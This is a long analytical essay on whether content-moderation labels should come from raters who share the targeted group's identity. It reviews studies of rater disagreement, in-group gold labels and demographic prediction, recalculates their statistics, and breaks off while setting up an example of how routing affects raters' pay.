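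The direction differed only slightly by race, and the difference explained 1.9% of the variation that remained after the model accounted for what all raters had in common. Explicit violence and disease metaphors predicted high scores more strongly for white raters, while Spanish-language quarrels and emotional commentary about race predicted them more strongly for raters of colour. This would fit the idea that in-group raters understand more of the context. However, these themes changed considerably when the researchers used a different model to convert words into numbers.

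White raters' average score was slightly higher than that of raters of colour (0.07 against 0.03, on a scale from about −8 to 6). Supporters of routing would predict the opposite, but the difference is weak evidence of how individuals judged. The score is an item response model's estimate of how hateful the comment is, after adjusting for each rater's strictness. If everyone who rated a comment has the same score for it, the difference reflects which comments the two groups happened to receive.

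### Comparing real groups with random ones

The Goyal experiment lacks a baseline, which is easier to build when many people rate the same item. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) propose shuffling demographic profiles among the raters while keeping each rater's labels fixed. The profile "Black woman" is then assigned to random raters, and repeating the shuffle and recalculating agreement many times shows how distinctive a group of that size looks by chance. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) uses the same procedure to test differences by political leaning.

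Prabhakaran and colleagues measure a group's distinctiveness as the agreement within it divided by its agreement with everyone else, so a score of 1 means membership makes no difference. They first applied this to 350 chatbot conversations that 104 Americans had each rated for safety. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Latine raters scored 1.14, which was significant only before correcting for the number of tests. After the correction, only white men still differed significantly, at 1.26, because they were unusually likely to call conversations safe.

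The results were different when 4,309 people from eight world regions rated social media posts for offensiveness. In six regions, raters agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders, and three of these results remained significant after the correction. Neither dataset matches raters to posts about their own group, so neither can show an in-group effect. But together they show that the relevant rater characteristics depend on the task, so a platform that routes tasks by race because race mattered in one dataset may be using the wrong characteristic for another.

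Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments that split raters into two opposing camps, and compared real groups with random groups of the same size. Race had a significant effect in three of the four datasets they tested, and differences between men and women were significant in two. The strongest result was for transgender raters, but it rests on only 31 data points. The result for transgender raters was also nearly the strongest in Giorgi's analysis of different data. The sign of the effect for African American raters varied between datasets, and is hard to interpret anyway because the paper's formula and its written explanation are inconsistent about what a positive value means.

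Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's warning about small panels applies directly to Goyal's design. In the two datasets with five or six raters per comment, some comments remained divided however they grouped the raters, so no characteristic of those raters, known or unknown, could explain the split. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough for reasonably reliable results. Giving every pool 20 raters would cost four times as much as Goyal's experiment for the same number of comments, but even a few thousand comments would show much more clearly which ones the groups really read differently.

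The average differences measured so far are much smaller than the gaps that make routing look decisive. If 90% of in-group raters and 30% of out-group raters would call an insult toxic, the odds ratio is 21. For identity attacks, the LGBTQ pool had a ratio of 1.10. At that ratio, if 30% of out-group raters would call a comment toxic, about 32% of in-group raters would. A majority of five in-group raters would then call it toxic 19% of the time, compared with 16% for five out-group raters. With Sachdeva's ratio of 1.42, the in-group figure rises to 28%, but that ratio is generous because it partly reflects leniency towards comments about white people.

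Average differences this small would rarely justify the cost of recruiting a separate pool. Routing could still matter a great deal for comments that the two groups read in opposite ways, like the remark about the killer's race, but none of these studies establishes how many such comments exist beyond what chance would produce. In-group raters would also clear some comments that outsiders flag, so a platform that adopts routing to catch more abuse may remove less of it.

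## Whether in-group labels make classifiers more accurate, and by whose standard

A tendency too weak to notice in any one rater can still affect a classifier, which learns from thousands of labels. *ModelCitizens* tested this by collecting in-group and out-group ratings of the same posts and training copies of one language model on each set. The copy trained on in-group labels was the most accurate, but the study also used in-group labels as the correct answers.

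### Missed and amplified harm across eight groups

The team began with 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of an earlier language model's toxic and harmless remarks about minorities. One of them is "All asians love kung fu movies." GPT-4o then wrote two Reddit-style discussions around each statement, one hostile and one friendly. In-group raters found about 85% of these discussions realistic, which added 4,302 posts and brought the total to 6,822. Using machine-written posts made it easier to cover many groups, but it may understate the value of in-group knowledge, because a language model is unlikely to invent a local code that only insiders recognise.

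The posts were about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three in-group and three out-group raters, from a total of 828, scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic, offensive or harmful it was to the group. The researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Amplified harm, where only the out-group panel objected, was more common overall than missed harm. Out-group raters gave higher scores than in-group raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower scores to posts about Asian people. Amplified harm was also more common than missed harm in posts about Jewish people, while the two were about equally common in posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims.

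The researchers suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about some of these groups and therefore overestimate the harm to them. But outsiders don't always overestimate. When Amin and colleagues asked people to estimate what share of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, the estimates tended to be too low. A platform therefore can't correct out-group labels by making them all a little stricter or milder, because the right adjustment depends on the group, the question and the kind of post.

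Chance could explain much of the 27.5% disagreement between panels. If every post split a population three to one, a majority of three random raters would side with the larger camp 84% of the time, so two such panels would disagree on about 26% of posts. Agreement among the actual raters was low, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, well below the usual minimum of 0.67. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a group difference than their number, because chance alone would not make one panel consistently stricter on posts about Black people and more lenient on posts about Asian people.

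Showing raters the surrounding conversation reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because raters missed more harm. For some groups, a platform could therefore reduce disagreement by showing raters the whole thread, without changing which raters it uses.

### A difference of two posts

For the training experiment, the researchers held back 669 posts for testing and used the other 6,153 to train copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained one copy on in-group labels, one on out-group labels and one on a majority vote of both panels.

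| Training labels | Accuracy | Correct posts out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% | 430 |
| Out-group | 72.3% | 484 |
| Pooled | 74.9% | 501 |
| In-group | 75.2% | 503 |

Training on any of the three sets of labels helped. Out-group labels produced 54 extra correct answers and in-group labels produced 73, so most of the improvement came from training on this kind of post rather than from the raters' identity. The original model also had low accuracy to begin with. About 40% of the collection is toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would score around 60% if the test posts have the same mix.

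The lead of in-group labels over pooled labels is 0.3 percentage points, or two posts. For an accuracy of p on n posts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 0.752 on 669 posts has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Another random set of 669 posts could easily have moved either score by more than the 0.3-point gap between them. If the two scores came from separate sets of posts, each set would need about 160,000 posts to show that a gap this small was unlikely to be chance.

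The same calculation gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for the difference between two such scores, which makes the 2.9-point lead over out-group labels look doubtful too. But it assumes the classifiers were tested on different posts, and they were tested on the same ones. Both will probably get easy posts right and oddly labelled posts wrong, so these posts add noise to each score without helping to separate the classifiers.

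A paired test removes that noise by counting only the posts on which exactly one classifier was correct. Let b be the number that only the in-group classifier got right and c the number that only its rival got right. McNemar's test uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the difference is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above about 1.96. Against the out-group classifier, b − c is 19. If b is 40 and c is 21, z is 2.4 and the lead is significant. If b is 70 and c is 51, z is only 1.7. The published scores fit both cases. The lead would be significant only if b and c added up to fewer than about 94 posts.

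The in-group classifier's lead over the one trained on pooled labels could be due to chance, however many posts the two classifiers disagreed on. Even if they had disagreed on only two posts and the in-group classifier had been right on both, chance alone would produce that result a quarter of the time.

A paired test also can't show how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the same model again. *ModelCitizens* reports one score for each set of labels, with no error bars. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) describes a newer experiment with five runs per model, in which results typically varied by one to three points from run to run. That experiment used a different kind of model, but variation of that size would exceed a lead of 0.3 points and could account for much of a lead of 2.9.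 Repeating the *ModelCitizens* experiment would take little computing time, as each training run took about half an hour on two graphics processors. The *ModelCitizens* release contains the data and the models trained on in-group labels, but not the models trained on out-group or pooled labels, so anyone who wants to run the paired test must first retrain those.

The in-group labels nearly tied with the pooled labels and cost less. They used three ratings per post, while the pooled labels used six, three in-group and three out-group. At 10 cents for an in-group rating and 5 cents for an out-group one, that is 30 cents per post against 45. A project that only wants to match in-group opinion would gain nothing here by adding the out-group ratings, though one that also cares about other readers might still want them.

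The in-group classifier improved on the original model by flagging fewer posts. It wrongly flagged about 80 fewer harmless posts and caught about eight fewer toxic ones. These are estimates derived from the published F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic posts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right. The in-group classifier might therefore suit a platform that wants to delete fewer harmless posts, but it would not help one that wants to remove more abuse.

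### An answer key from the same raters

The researchers used in-group labels as gold labels for the test as well as for training, so the in-group panel's labels determined which posts in that count were "harmless" and which were "toxic". The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts, so a perfect copy of the out-group panel's labels would score only about 72.5% on the test. The classifier trained on out-group labels scored 72.3%. By this measure, matching its raters more closely would have gained it almost nothing, and it lost points wherever they disagreed with the in-group panel.

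If out-group labels had been the answer key, the in-group panel would have been the one limited to 72.5%, and the classifier trained on out-group labels would probably have come first. The experiment therefore measures how closely each classifier agrees with three members of the targeted group, not which panel judged the posts better, and labels from that group would be expected to help. The classifiers of Goyal and colleagues had the opposite disadvantage, because raters not chosen for their identity had supplied most of their test labels.

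A score of 72.5% may not be poor. If the group split three to one on every post, a second panel of three in-group raters would match the first on only 74% of posts. Nobody recruited a second panel, so out-group raters may have predicted the in-group panel's labels almost as well as other members of the group would have. The researchers also split the data by post rather than by rater, so the same person's ratings can appear in both training and test data. A classifier could gain a few points by learning particular raters' habits, but it would lose that gain with new raters.

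Gupta and colleagues' more elaborate system has the same limitation. It predicts how raters of a given race will judge a comment about a given race, with one component for the rater's group and another for the target group. On the Berkeley hate speech corpus, it reached an average F1 score of 0.65, against 0.49 for a model that used the target's group but not the rater's. But the researchers scored every model on predictions for raters who shared the target's race, so the result shows that knowing the rater's group helps a model predict in-group judgements. Even then, the best version missed 30% of the comments about Black people that it should have flagged and 47% of those about Asian people.

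The system also makes the choice of standard unusually visible, because an operator sets how much weight to give each group's predicted judgement. Gupta and colleagues list four schemes: more weight for the targeted group, equal weight for all groups, weights that follow a platform's policy, and weights based on expertise. Suppose such a system covered sexual orientation and predicted an 80% chance that an LGBTQ rater would call the library comment toxic and a 30% chance that any other rater would. The table shows how the weights change the result if the platform removes comments that score above 50%.

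| Weight on LGBTQ raters | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Removed |
| 50% | 55% | Removed |
| 4.5%, their share of the population | 32% | Stays up |

The underlying predictions are the same in all three rows, so more accurate predictions would not settle which row to use.

### When the group's reaction is the fact

Defenders of in-group gold labels can reply that there is no standard for offence independent of people's reactions. If "toxic" means that a comment hurts or drives away the people it is about, the classifier should predict those people's reactions. Using their labels to judge its accuracy is then no more circular than surveying voters to learn their opinions.

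Duan and colleagues treat the percentage of women who would find a comment toxic as a real quantity that researchers can estimate well or badly, though they deny that a comment is toxic or harmless in itself. Both a classifier and a panel of three women can therefore be wrong about how women would react.

On this reading, an in-group gold label is a very small opinion poll, so it matters who was sampled and what they were asked. In *ModelCitizens*, nine in ten of the Jewish raters were men and 97% of the Black raters were Christian. Asking about harm to the community also makes for a poor poll, because raters may answer on behalf of other people. A Jewish woman who was not bothered by a post but thought it would upset her grandparents might reasonably have given it a 4.

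Someone who accepts the argument from authority can go further and adopt the group's labels as the standard because the decision belongs to the group. That position is coherent, but a classifier's accuracy can't then be evidence for it. A score of 75.2% would show how closely the classifier matches the group's labels, not whether those labels are a good standard.

Cercas Curry and colleagues reject the reply when the label is sexism, racism or another "ism" rather than offence. They cite the European Institute for Gender Equality, which links sexism to beliefs about the nature of women and men and the roles they should play. By that definition, the out-group raters might have been right about some of the posts about women that *ModelCitizens* counts as amplified harm.

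### Applying a platform's rule or a law

A content moderator usually has to decide whether a post breaks a rule, not whether anyone dislikes it. Röttger and colleagues mention guidelines for Facebook's moderators that were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. When the rule is written down, the in-group's judgment is not the only standard for labels, because an annotator from any group can misapply the rule.

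Suppose a platform bans slurs, threats and calls to keep people out of public places because of their sexual orientation. The comment that gay couples "already have the parade, and now they want the library too" contains no slur or threat. People could disagree about whether it calls for exclusion, but a gay rater could find it hostile and still conclude that the rule permits it. If the platform instead asks raters whether comments like this are toxic to gay people and trains a classifier on the answers, the classifier will remove comments that the platform's rules allow.

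Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same things differently depending on whether they are asked a factual question, such as whether a photo shows fried food, or a normative one, such as whether the meal breaks a canteen's rules. Models trained on the factual answers often judge rule violations more harshly than people do, according to MIT's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*. It would be risky to use answers about harm to a community in place of answers about a policy.

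Language models can also confuse the two tasks. When Amin and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning, the models drifted from estimating how many people would object to a comment towards assessing whether it met a definition of toxicity. For some models, this made the estimates considerably worse.

*ModelCitizens* includes one test that involves rules, using HateModerate, a set of posts for checking whether a classifier follows Facebook's policies. The classifier trained on in-group labels had an F1 score of 76.0, compared with 74.3 for the original model. But the researchers did not report scores for classifiers trained on out-group or pooled labels. Those labels might have produced the same small gain, so the test gives no reason to prefer in-group raters for applying a rule.

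Raters from the targeted group can still help where a rule depends on something they are more likely to know. If the platform bans slurs, raters have to recognise a new one, or notice that two friends are using an old one affectionately. The platform could ask in-group raters about such uses and leave the rest of the decision to anyone who has learned the policy. Asking raters to record the guideline behind each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes, would show which rules depend on this kind of knowledge. The paper cites an earlier project on antisemitism that required raters to do this for every item.

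The targeted group's reaction can be even less central when the standard is a law. Under a statute against inciting hatred, the test may be how a speech is likely to affect its audience, most of whom may be outsiders. Members of the targeted group can explain what a coded phrase means, but they have no obvious advantage in predicting whether it will stir up other people. A court would decide what counts as incitement, and Röttger and colleagues note that even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation.

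Bhandari asks "whose truth is the ground truth" and ties the answer to the purpose of the dataset. The same approach settles much of the argument about who should label:

| What the label should record | What could show that it is wrong | Who should label |
|---|---|---|
| How the targeted group reacts | The reactions of many other members | In-group raters, speaking for themselves |
| How a platform's users react | A larger sample of users | A random or representative pool |
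| Whether a post relies on a stereotype | Evidence that the stereotype circulates | People who know it, whatever their identity |
| Whether a post breaks a rule | The text of the rule and decisions on appeal | Trained raters, with in-group advice on meaning |

A project's purpose may not match what its raters did. Bhandari classified 18 of 22 public hate speech datasets as mainly prescriptive, so on his advice most of them had little need for in-group raters. He rated HateXplain highly prescriptive, yet the three raters failed to agree on nearly half of its training posts. Either many raters misapplied the definition of hate speech, or it didn't settle these cases and they relied on their own views. In the second case, their identity may have mattered more than the project's designers intended.

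### Tests that in-group labels could fail

A fair test needs to score classifiers against labels that don't favor in-group raters by definition. If the aim is to predict how a group reacts, researchers could train classifiers on labels from different sets of raters, then test them against the reactions of in-group readers who labeled none of the training data. These readers should give their own reaction to each post, not guess how their community would react. If 60% of the group would react a certain way to a post, an estimate from 50 readers would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the error with three readers.

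This test would still use the targeted group's standard, but in-group labels could do worse on it if they came from too few people or from people unlike the rest of the group. Duan and colleagues have shown that outsiders' estimates can be more accurate than a handful of expensive in-group ratings.

Their data also allow a similar test of human raters, because one group of people estimated each gender's reactions and a different group's reactions served as the standard. Amin and colleagues analysed the estimates and found that people predicted their own gender's reactions better than the other gender's. The difference was large when women estimated men's reactions and smaller when men estimated women's. This is evidence for an in-group advantage that doesn't depend on assuming the estimators were right. It covers only gender, though, and no classifier was trained on the estimates.

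Fresh readers would need to judge only the posts on which two classifiers differ, because when the classifiers agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they differ on 100 of every 1,000 posts, paying 50 in-group readers 10 cents each per post to judge those 100 would cost $500, compared with $5,000 for all 1,000. One classifier would have to match the readers' majority on at least 61 of the 100 for its lead to be statistically significant. The result would show which classifier is better, but not how accurate either one is overall.

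A platform could also compare classifiers with users' reports. It would run both on new posts without letting either remove anything, then see which one had flagged more of the posts that users later reported. Reports come from people reading real posts in context, which is an advantage over paid raters reading machine-written ones. But organised groups report posts to silence their opponents, and people whom abuse has driven off the platform report nothing. The platform also rarely knows whether the person reporting belongs to the targeted group. If its existing moderation system had already removed the worst posts, users could not have reported them.

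Appeals test for a different mistake. When a reviewer restores a post on appeal, the platform learns that the removal was probably wrong under its rules. Appeals don't reveal abusive posts that stayed up, and authors who doubt that they will succeed may not appeal. To test for both mistakes, a platform could draw a random sample of posts, some removed and some not, and have reviewers apply the policy without seeing the classifiers' decisions. It could then compare a classifier trained on in-group labels with one trained on out-group labels, using the same posts. The in-group labels would produce more accurate results only if they helped the classifier apply the rule.

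## How well shared identity predicts a person's judgement

A platform that sends a comment to three or five in-group raters relies heavily on what those raters have in common. Researchers have studied this by measuring how much group members agree with each other, trying to predict people's ratings from their demographic details, and comparing raters who passed a screen for relevant experience with those who did not.

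### Disagreement over reclaimed slurs

If members of a group share any special understanding, it should cover the slurs that some of them have reclaimed. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Black raters judged 100 posts containing the n-word, LGBTQIA+ raters judged 100 containing the f-word (an anti-gay slur), and women judged 100 containing the b-word. Raters identified whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and the context in which the writer used it. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

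Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, far below the usual minimum of 0.67. Within rounding, these figures are simple averages over seven questions, one of them optional, so the results for single questions are more informative:

| Question | B-word | F-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a derogatory use? | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
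| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

The negative figure may be misleading. Suppose six raters each judge 100 posts in which an outsider uses the n-word. All six would report 70 of the posts, and five of the six would report each of the other 30. Pairs of raters then agree 90% of the time on average, yet alpha is −0.05, because 95% of all answers are the same. Something like this could have happened here, since both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it. The low figures for the other questions are harder to dismiss.

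Some of the disagreement was about what a post meant rather than the group's attitude to the word. Raters saw no profile, thread or replies. One post joked about people who "want a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. Some of the f-word posts were about cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog. More context would probably have settled cases like these with the same raters.

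The study is also small, with 21 raters recruited through AI networks, and the researchers gave them no training. In one passage of the paper, six raters judged the f-word and nine judged the b-word, but in another the numbers are reversed. The paper's counts of missing answers fit the first version, and they show that the b-word raters left almost 12% of the required answers blank.

### Comparing insiders with outsiders

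No out-group raters judged these posts, so the study can't show whether outsiders would have done as well. Agreement within a group can be low even when the difference between groups is large. If 70% of in-group raters would report each of 50 posts and 30% would report each of another 50, alpha among them would be about 0.16, close to the f-word result. If outsiders misread every post, mistaking affection for abuse and abuse for affection, their percentages would be reversed but their alpha would be the same.

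A majority of five in-group raters would match the group's prevailing view of a post 84% of the time, compared with 16% for a majority of five outsiders. Real outsiders are unlikely to be wrong that often, but alpha within one group would be the same if they were. With 25 in-group raters, the majority would match the group's view 98% of the time. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to ask more members of the group, but not to replace them with outsiders.

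The useful comparison is the one that Prabhakaran and colleagues made between agreement within a group and agreement with everyone else. These are some of the figures behind their ratios for the chatbot conversations:

| Raters | Agreement with each other | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |

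Black raters agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.193) about as much as they agreed with outsiders, which suggests that being Black made no difference. Agreement among Black raters alone would have been much weaker evidence for that conclusion. Asian women agreed more with other people than with each other, so "Asian woman" would have been a poor basis for choosing raters for this task. But that result was significant only before the correction for multiple tests, and it comes from nine women.

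Perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that held for yes-or-no questions, two raters with identical settled opinions could disagree on a quarter of posts. With equal numbers of yes and no answers, their alpha would be only 0.5.

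### Predicting one person's ratings

Another approach is to test whether a rater's identity helps a model predict that person's answers. Orlikowski and colleagues did this in 2023 with 111,780 toxicity ratings from the survey by Kumar's team. The 5,002 raters had each given about 22 ratings.

The researchers trained three kinds of model. The baseline had a separate output for each rater, which learned from that rater's own labels. The second kind added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, with separate versions for age, education and sexual orientation. The third kind had the same extra layer but grouped raters at random, to check whether any improvement came just from making the model larger. The table shows some of the F1 scores (out of 100), averaged over toxic and non-toxic labels so that both count equally.

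| Raters | Own labels only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Bachelor's degree | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 |

None of the differences was significant, and for most groups the random version scored highest. Once a model had learned from a person's own ratings, adding that person's demographic group did not measurably improve its predictions.

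This evidence against identity routing is weaker than it may seem. The models did not include race, and only 134 of the raters described themselves as homosexual. The comments were a general selection from social media, so most were probably not about the rater's group. Orlikowski and colleagues expected group information to help more when the comments are about the raters' groups. The experiment did not test whether knowing that a rater is gay helps predict their view of the library comment.

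In 2025, *Beyond Demographics* extended the comparison to five datasets, with 2,614 American raters and 21,632 texts. Besides offensiveness and chatbot safety, the ratings covered intimacy, politeness and sentiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an identification number for the rater. The number lets the model connect a new text with the ratings the same person gave in training, though it contains no information about that person.

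Demographic details improved the predictions a little, and the identification number improved them much more. Giving the model both worked no better than the number alone. The researchers repeated each test 30 times, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain these results.

The models were then tested on people whose ratings were not used in training. A rater's ID number could not help with these new people, but demographic details gave almost no improvement either. If the models had learned how Black women or older men tend to rate, those details should have improved predictions for new members of the same groups.

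Demographic details seem to have helped the model because a detailed profile can identify an individual rater. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so the model could learn his rating habits from his profile. The details helped most with raters who had a unique profile, and gave no consistent benefit for those with a common one. The researchers also mention that people with rare profiles may have had more distinctive experiences, but that would not explain why the benefit disappeared with new raters.

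When a platform recruits annotators, it usually knows only what they have entered on a form. These results suggest that this information will do little to predict how a person rates texts in general. But the texts were not chosen to concern the raters' own groups, and the profiles did not include religion or sexual orientation.

A platform can predict a person's judgement better from a short trial than from their demographic details. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of the raters in each dataset and tested them on the other half. Giving the models some of each new rater's earlier ratings significantly improved predictions in all four large datasets. Demographic details generally gave a small, insignificant improvement, except in a survey of political opinions, where knowing people's political affiliation helped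 a great deal.

The team also had a language model turn each person's earlier ratings into a short description of the values they seemed to express. These descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings, and grouping people by description predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Predictions were generally most accurate when they used both the descriptions and demographic details, so identity still added some information.

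### Where personal details do help

Other experiments have found demographic information more useful. Fleisig and colleagues improved their predictions by adding it, whereas adding annotators' identification numbers made their model worse than one given only the comment. *Beyond Demographics* acknowledges the conflict and suggests that differences between datasets and model designs may explain it.

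*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) reports that, for hate speech, demographic details helped most when raters had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. The training labels then gave the model clear examples to learn from, and the test comments were ambiguous enough for the rater's identity to matter. Shuffling the details among raters made the predictions worse, which suggests that the model had found a real connection between identity and labels. Comments like the one about gay couples and the library are ambiguous in this way, so general datasets may understate the value of identity for the comments that platforms would route to matched annotators.

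Richer personal information can also improve predictions more than a few demographic categories do. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, the news content alone explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly people reacted. Adding a wide range of personal details raised this to 28.6%. A model that estimated each person's individual tendency instead of using those details reached 31.7%, so even this unusually full set of details missed some individual differences. Emotional arousal differs from a judgement about hate speech, and may depend more on the reader.

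### Screening for experience or bringing it to mind

Answers on a demographic form may predict labels poorly because raters don't think about the relevant experience while they label. Munir and colleagues tested this by combining the two comparisons described earlier, screened against unscreened raters and conversation against no conversation. Each of their 104 raters scored ten posts for harm from 1 to 5.

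In the conversation condition, raters first read about a local dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority religious holiday. A chatbot then asked them up to five questions about their own lives and wrote a first-person summary of their answers, which they could reread while labelling. These were the average scores in each condition:

| Raters | Felt relevance | Harm |
|---|---|---|
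| Relevant experience, with conversation | 3.51 | 3.16 |
| Relevant experience, no conversation | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| No such experience, with conversation | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| No such experience, no conversation | 2.68 | 2.68 |

The conversation had a significant effect on harm scores (p = .029) and screening did not (p = .61), but this doesn't show that screening has no effect. The table implies average harm scores of about 3.04 for raters with relevant experience and 2.91 for the rest. A rough calculation from the published results gives a 95% confidence interval for that difference of about −0.2 to 0.4, which includes both zero and an effect as large as the conversation's.

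The screen was also cruder than identity routing would be. For posts about gender and sexuality, the experienced group could include women of any orientation, gay and bisexual men, and non-binary people, while the comparison group was straight men. A straight woman counted as having relevant experience when she judged the statement "There are two genders". For posts about immigration, the screen grouped together everyone who had moved to their current country, whatever their reasons. A closer match between raters and posts might have produced a larger difference or no difference.

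The 30 posts were synthetic, and the researchers selected them to sound innocent to people unfamiliar with the ideas behind them. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Screening and conversation would probably make less difference on ordinary posts, many of which are plainly abusive or harmless.

The conversation also reduced agreement, with alpha falling from 0.111 to 0.066. Munir and colleagues see this as evidence that raters were drawing on their own experience. They argue that if the conversation had only hinted that the posts were harmful, raters should have moved closer together. The results fit this argument better for some posts than for others. For posts about gender, average harm barely changed (2.94 to 2.88) while opinions became more varied, as the researchers would expect. For posts about religion alone, average harm rose from 2.53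 to 3.33 and the spread stayed about the same, which is what a hint would produce. For posts about immigration, agreement rose slightly.

The comparison group had no conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recalling one's own life from the effect of reading about a dispute or talking to a chatbot. A chatbot conversation about an unrelated subject would have been a better control. In five of the twelve summaries that the researchers checked, the chatbot had also added or changed something that the conversation did not support, so some raters were rereading a partly inaccurate account of themselves as they worked.

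The written explanations suggest why a screen can miss relevant experience. In a sample of 24 raters, those without the screened-for experience referred to some part of their background in 10% of their explanations without the conversation and 48% with it. They often mentioned experience that the screen didn't cover. Some people who judged posts about gender, for instance, wrote about class or the region where they grew up. Personal background did not always make raters stricter, and several cited their own position as a reason for giving a low harm score.

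### Small gaps and large numbers

There is evidence that groups differ on average, but also that identity barely predicts individual ratings. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) helps explain how both can be true. It estimates how much of the variation in people's answers comes from personal characteristics and how much from the text. The last column of the table shows the variation that neither explains.

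| What people answered | Personal characteristics | The text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets (Sap's team) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity of online comments (Kumar's team) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | not applicable | 28.1% |

Personal characteristics, including attitudes and online habits as well as demographics, explained at most 10.6% of the variation in any of the ten rating datasets. The same kind of information explained most of the variation in how Americans voted. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarisation has made votes easier to predict, and that tweets leave more room for personal interpretation.

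Their method estimates one effect for each characteristic across all the texts in a dataset. If gay raters were stricter only about comments on gay people, and few comments were on that subject, the method would find almost no effect of sexual orientation. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much identity matters for comments routed to raters who share the identity discussed.

Even for those comments, a real difference between groups can explain little about individuals. Suppose that 30% of out-group raters would call a certain kind of comment toxic. With Sachdeva's odds ratio of 1.42, about 38% of in-group raters would do so. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, group membership would explain about 0.7% of the variation in answers. Knowing a rater's group would not change the best guess of their answer, which would be "not toxic" for both groups.

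The same difference matters much more in a large dataset. Ten thousand in-group ratings would include about 3,800 "toxic" answers, while the same number of out-group ratings would include 3,000. A classifier trained on the share of "toxic" votes from in-group raters would give these comments higher scores than one trained on the out-group share, and a platform that removed everything above a fixed score could remove many more of them.

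Two groups can also give the same average rating but differ in how much their members disagree. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment complaining about old men who tell women what to do with their bodies, and the average offensiveness rating was the same for both groups. All four men chose one of two neighbouring answers near the middle of the scale, whereas two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Four women are too few to show how women in general would react, but a dataset that kept only the averages would lose the disagreement among these four.

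After a small number of labels, a person's own record predicts their judgement better than their group does. In the earlier invented example, in-group raters flag 55 of 100 comments on average and out-group raters flag 45, with a standard deviation of 15. The table assumes that half of the raters belong to each group, and shows how far off a platform's best estimate of one rater's total would typically be.

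| What the platform knows about the rater | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8 comments |
| The rater's group | 15.0 comments |
| One earlier label on a similar comment | 15.0 comments |
| Twenty earlier labels | 8.8 comments |
| Twenty earlier labels and the group | 8.7 comments |

In this example, one earlier label is as informative as the rater's group, and after twenty labels the group adds almost nothing. That would explain why demographic details did not improve Orlikowski and colleagues' model when it already had a rater's own labels. However, the earlier labels must concern similar comments. Twenty judgements about road repairs would be much less useful for predicting how someone will read a comment about gay couples, so the rater's identity might still help there.

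A platform could therefore recruit widely, give everyone the same twenty comments about gay people, and keep the raters whose answers come closest to those of gay readers. This would select some straight raters and reject some gay applicants. But the platform would first have to ask many gay readers to judge the comments, because gay readers disagree with each other.

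## Whether assigning work by identity is fair and lawful

A platform that decides who may label a comment also decides who gets paid for it. A straight rater who never receives the library comment loses only a few cents, but missing such comments for a year could matter to someone who relies on this work for income.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 raters, 45 of whom are LGBTQ, and buys five ratings at 5 cents each for 100,000 comments. One comment in ten is about LGBTQ people. The platform spends $25,000 in total, and each rater's earnings depend on how it assigns the comments:

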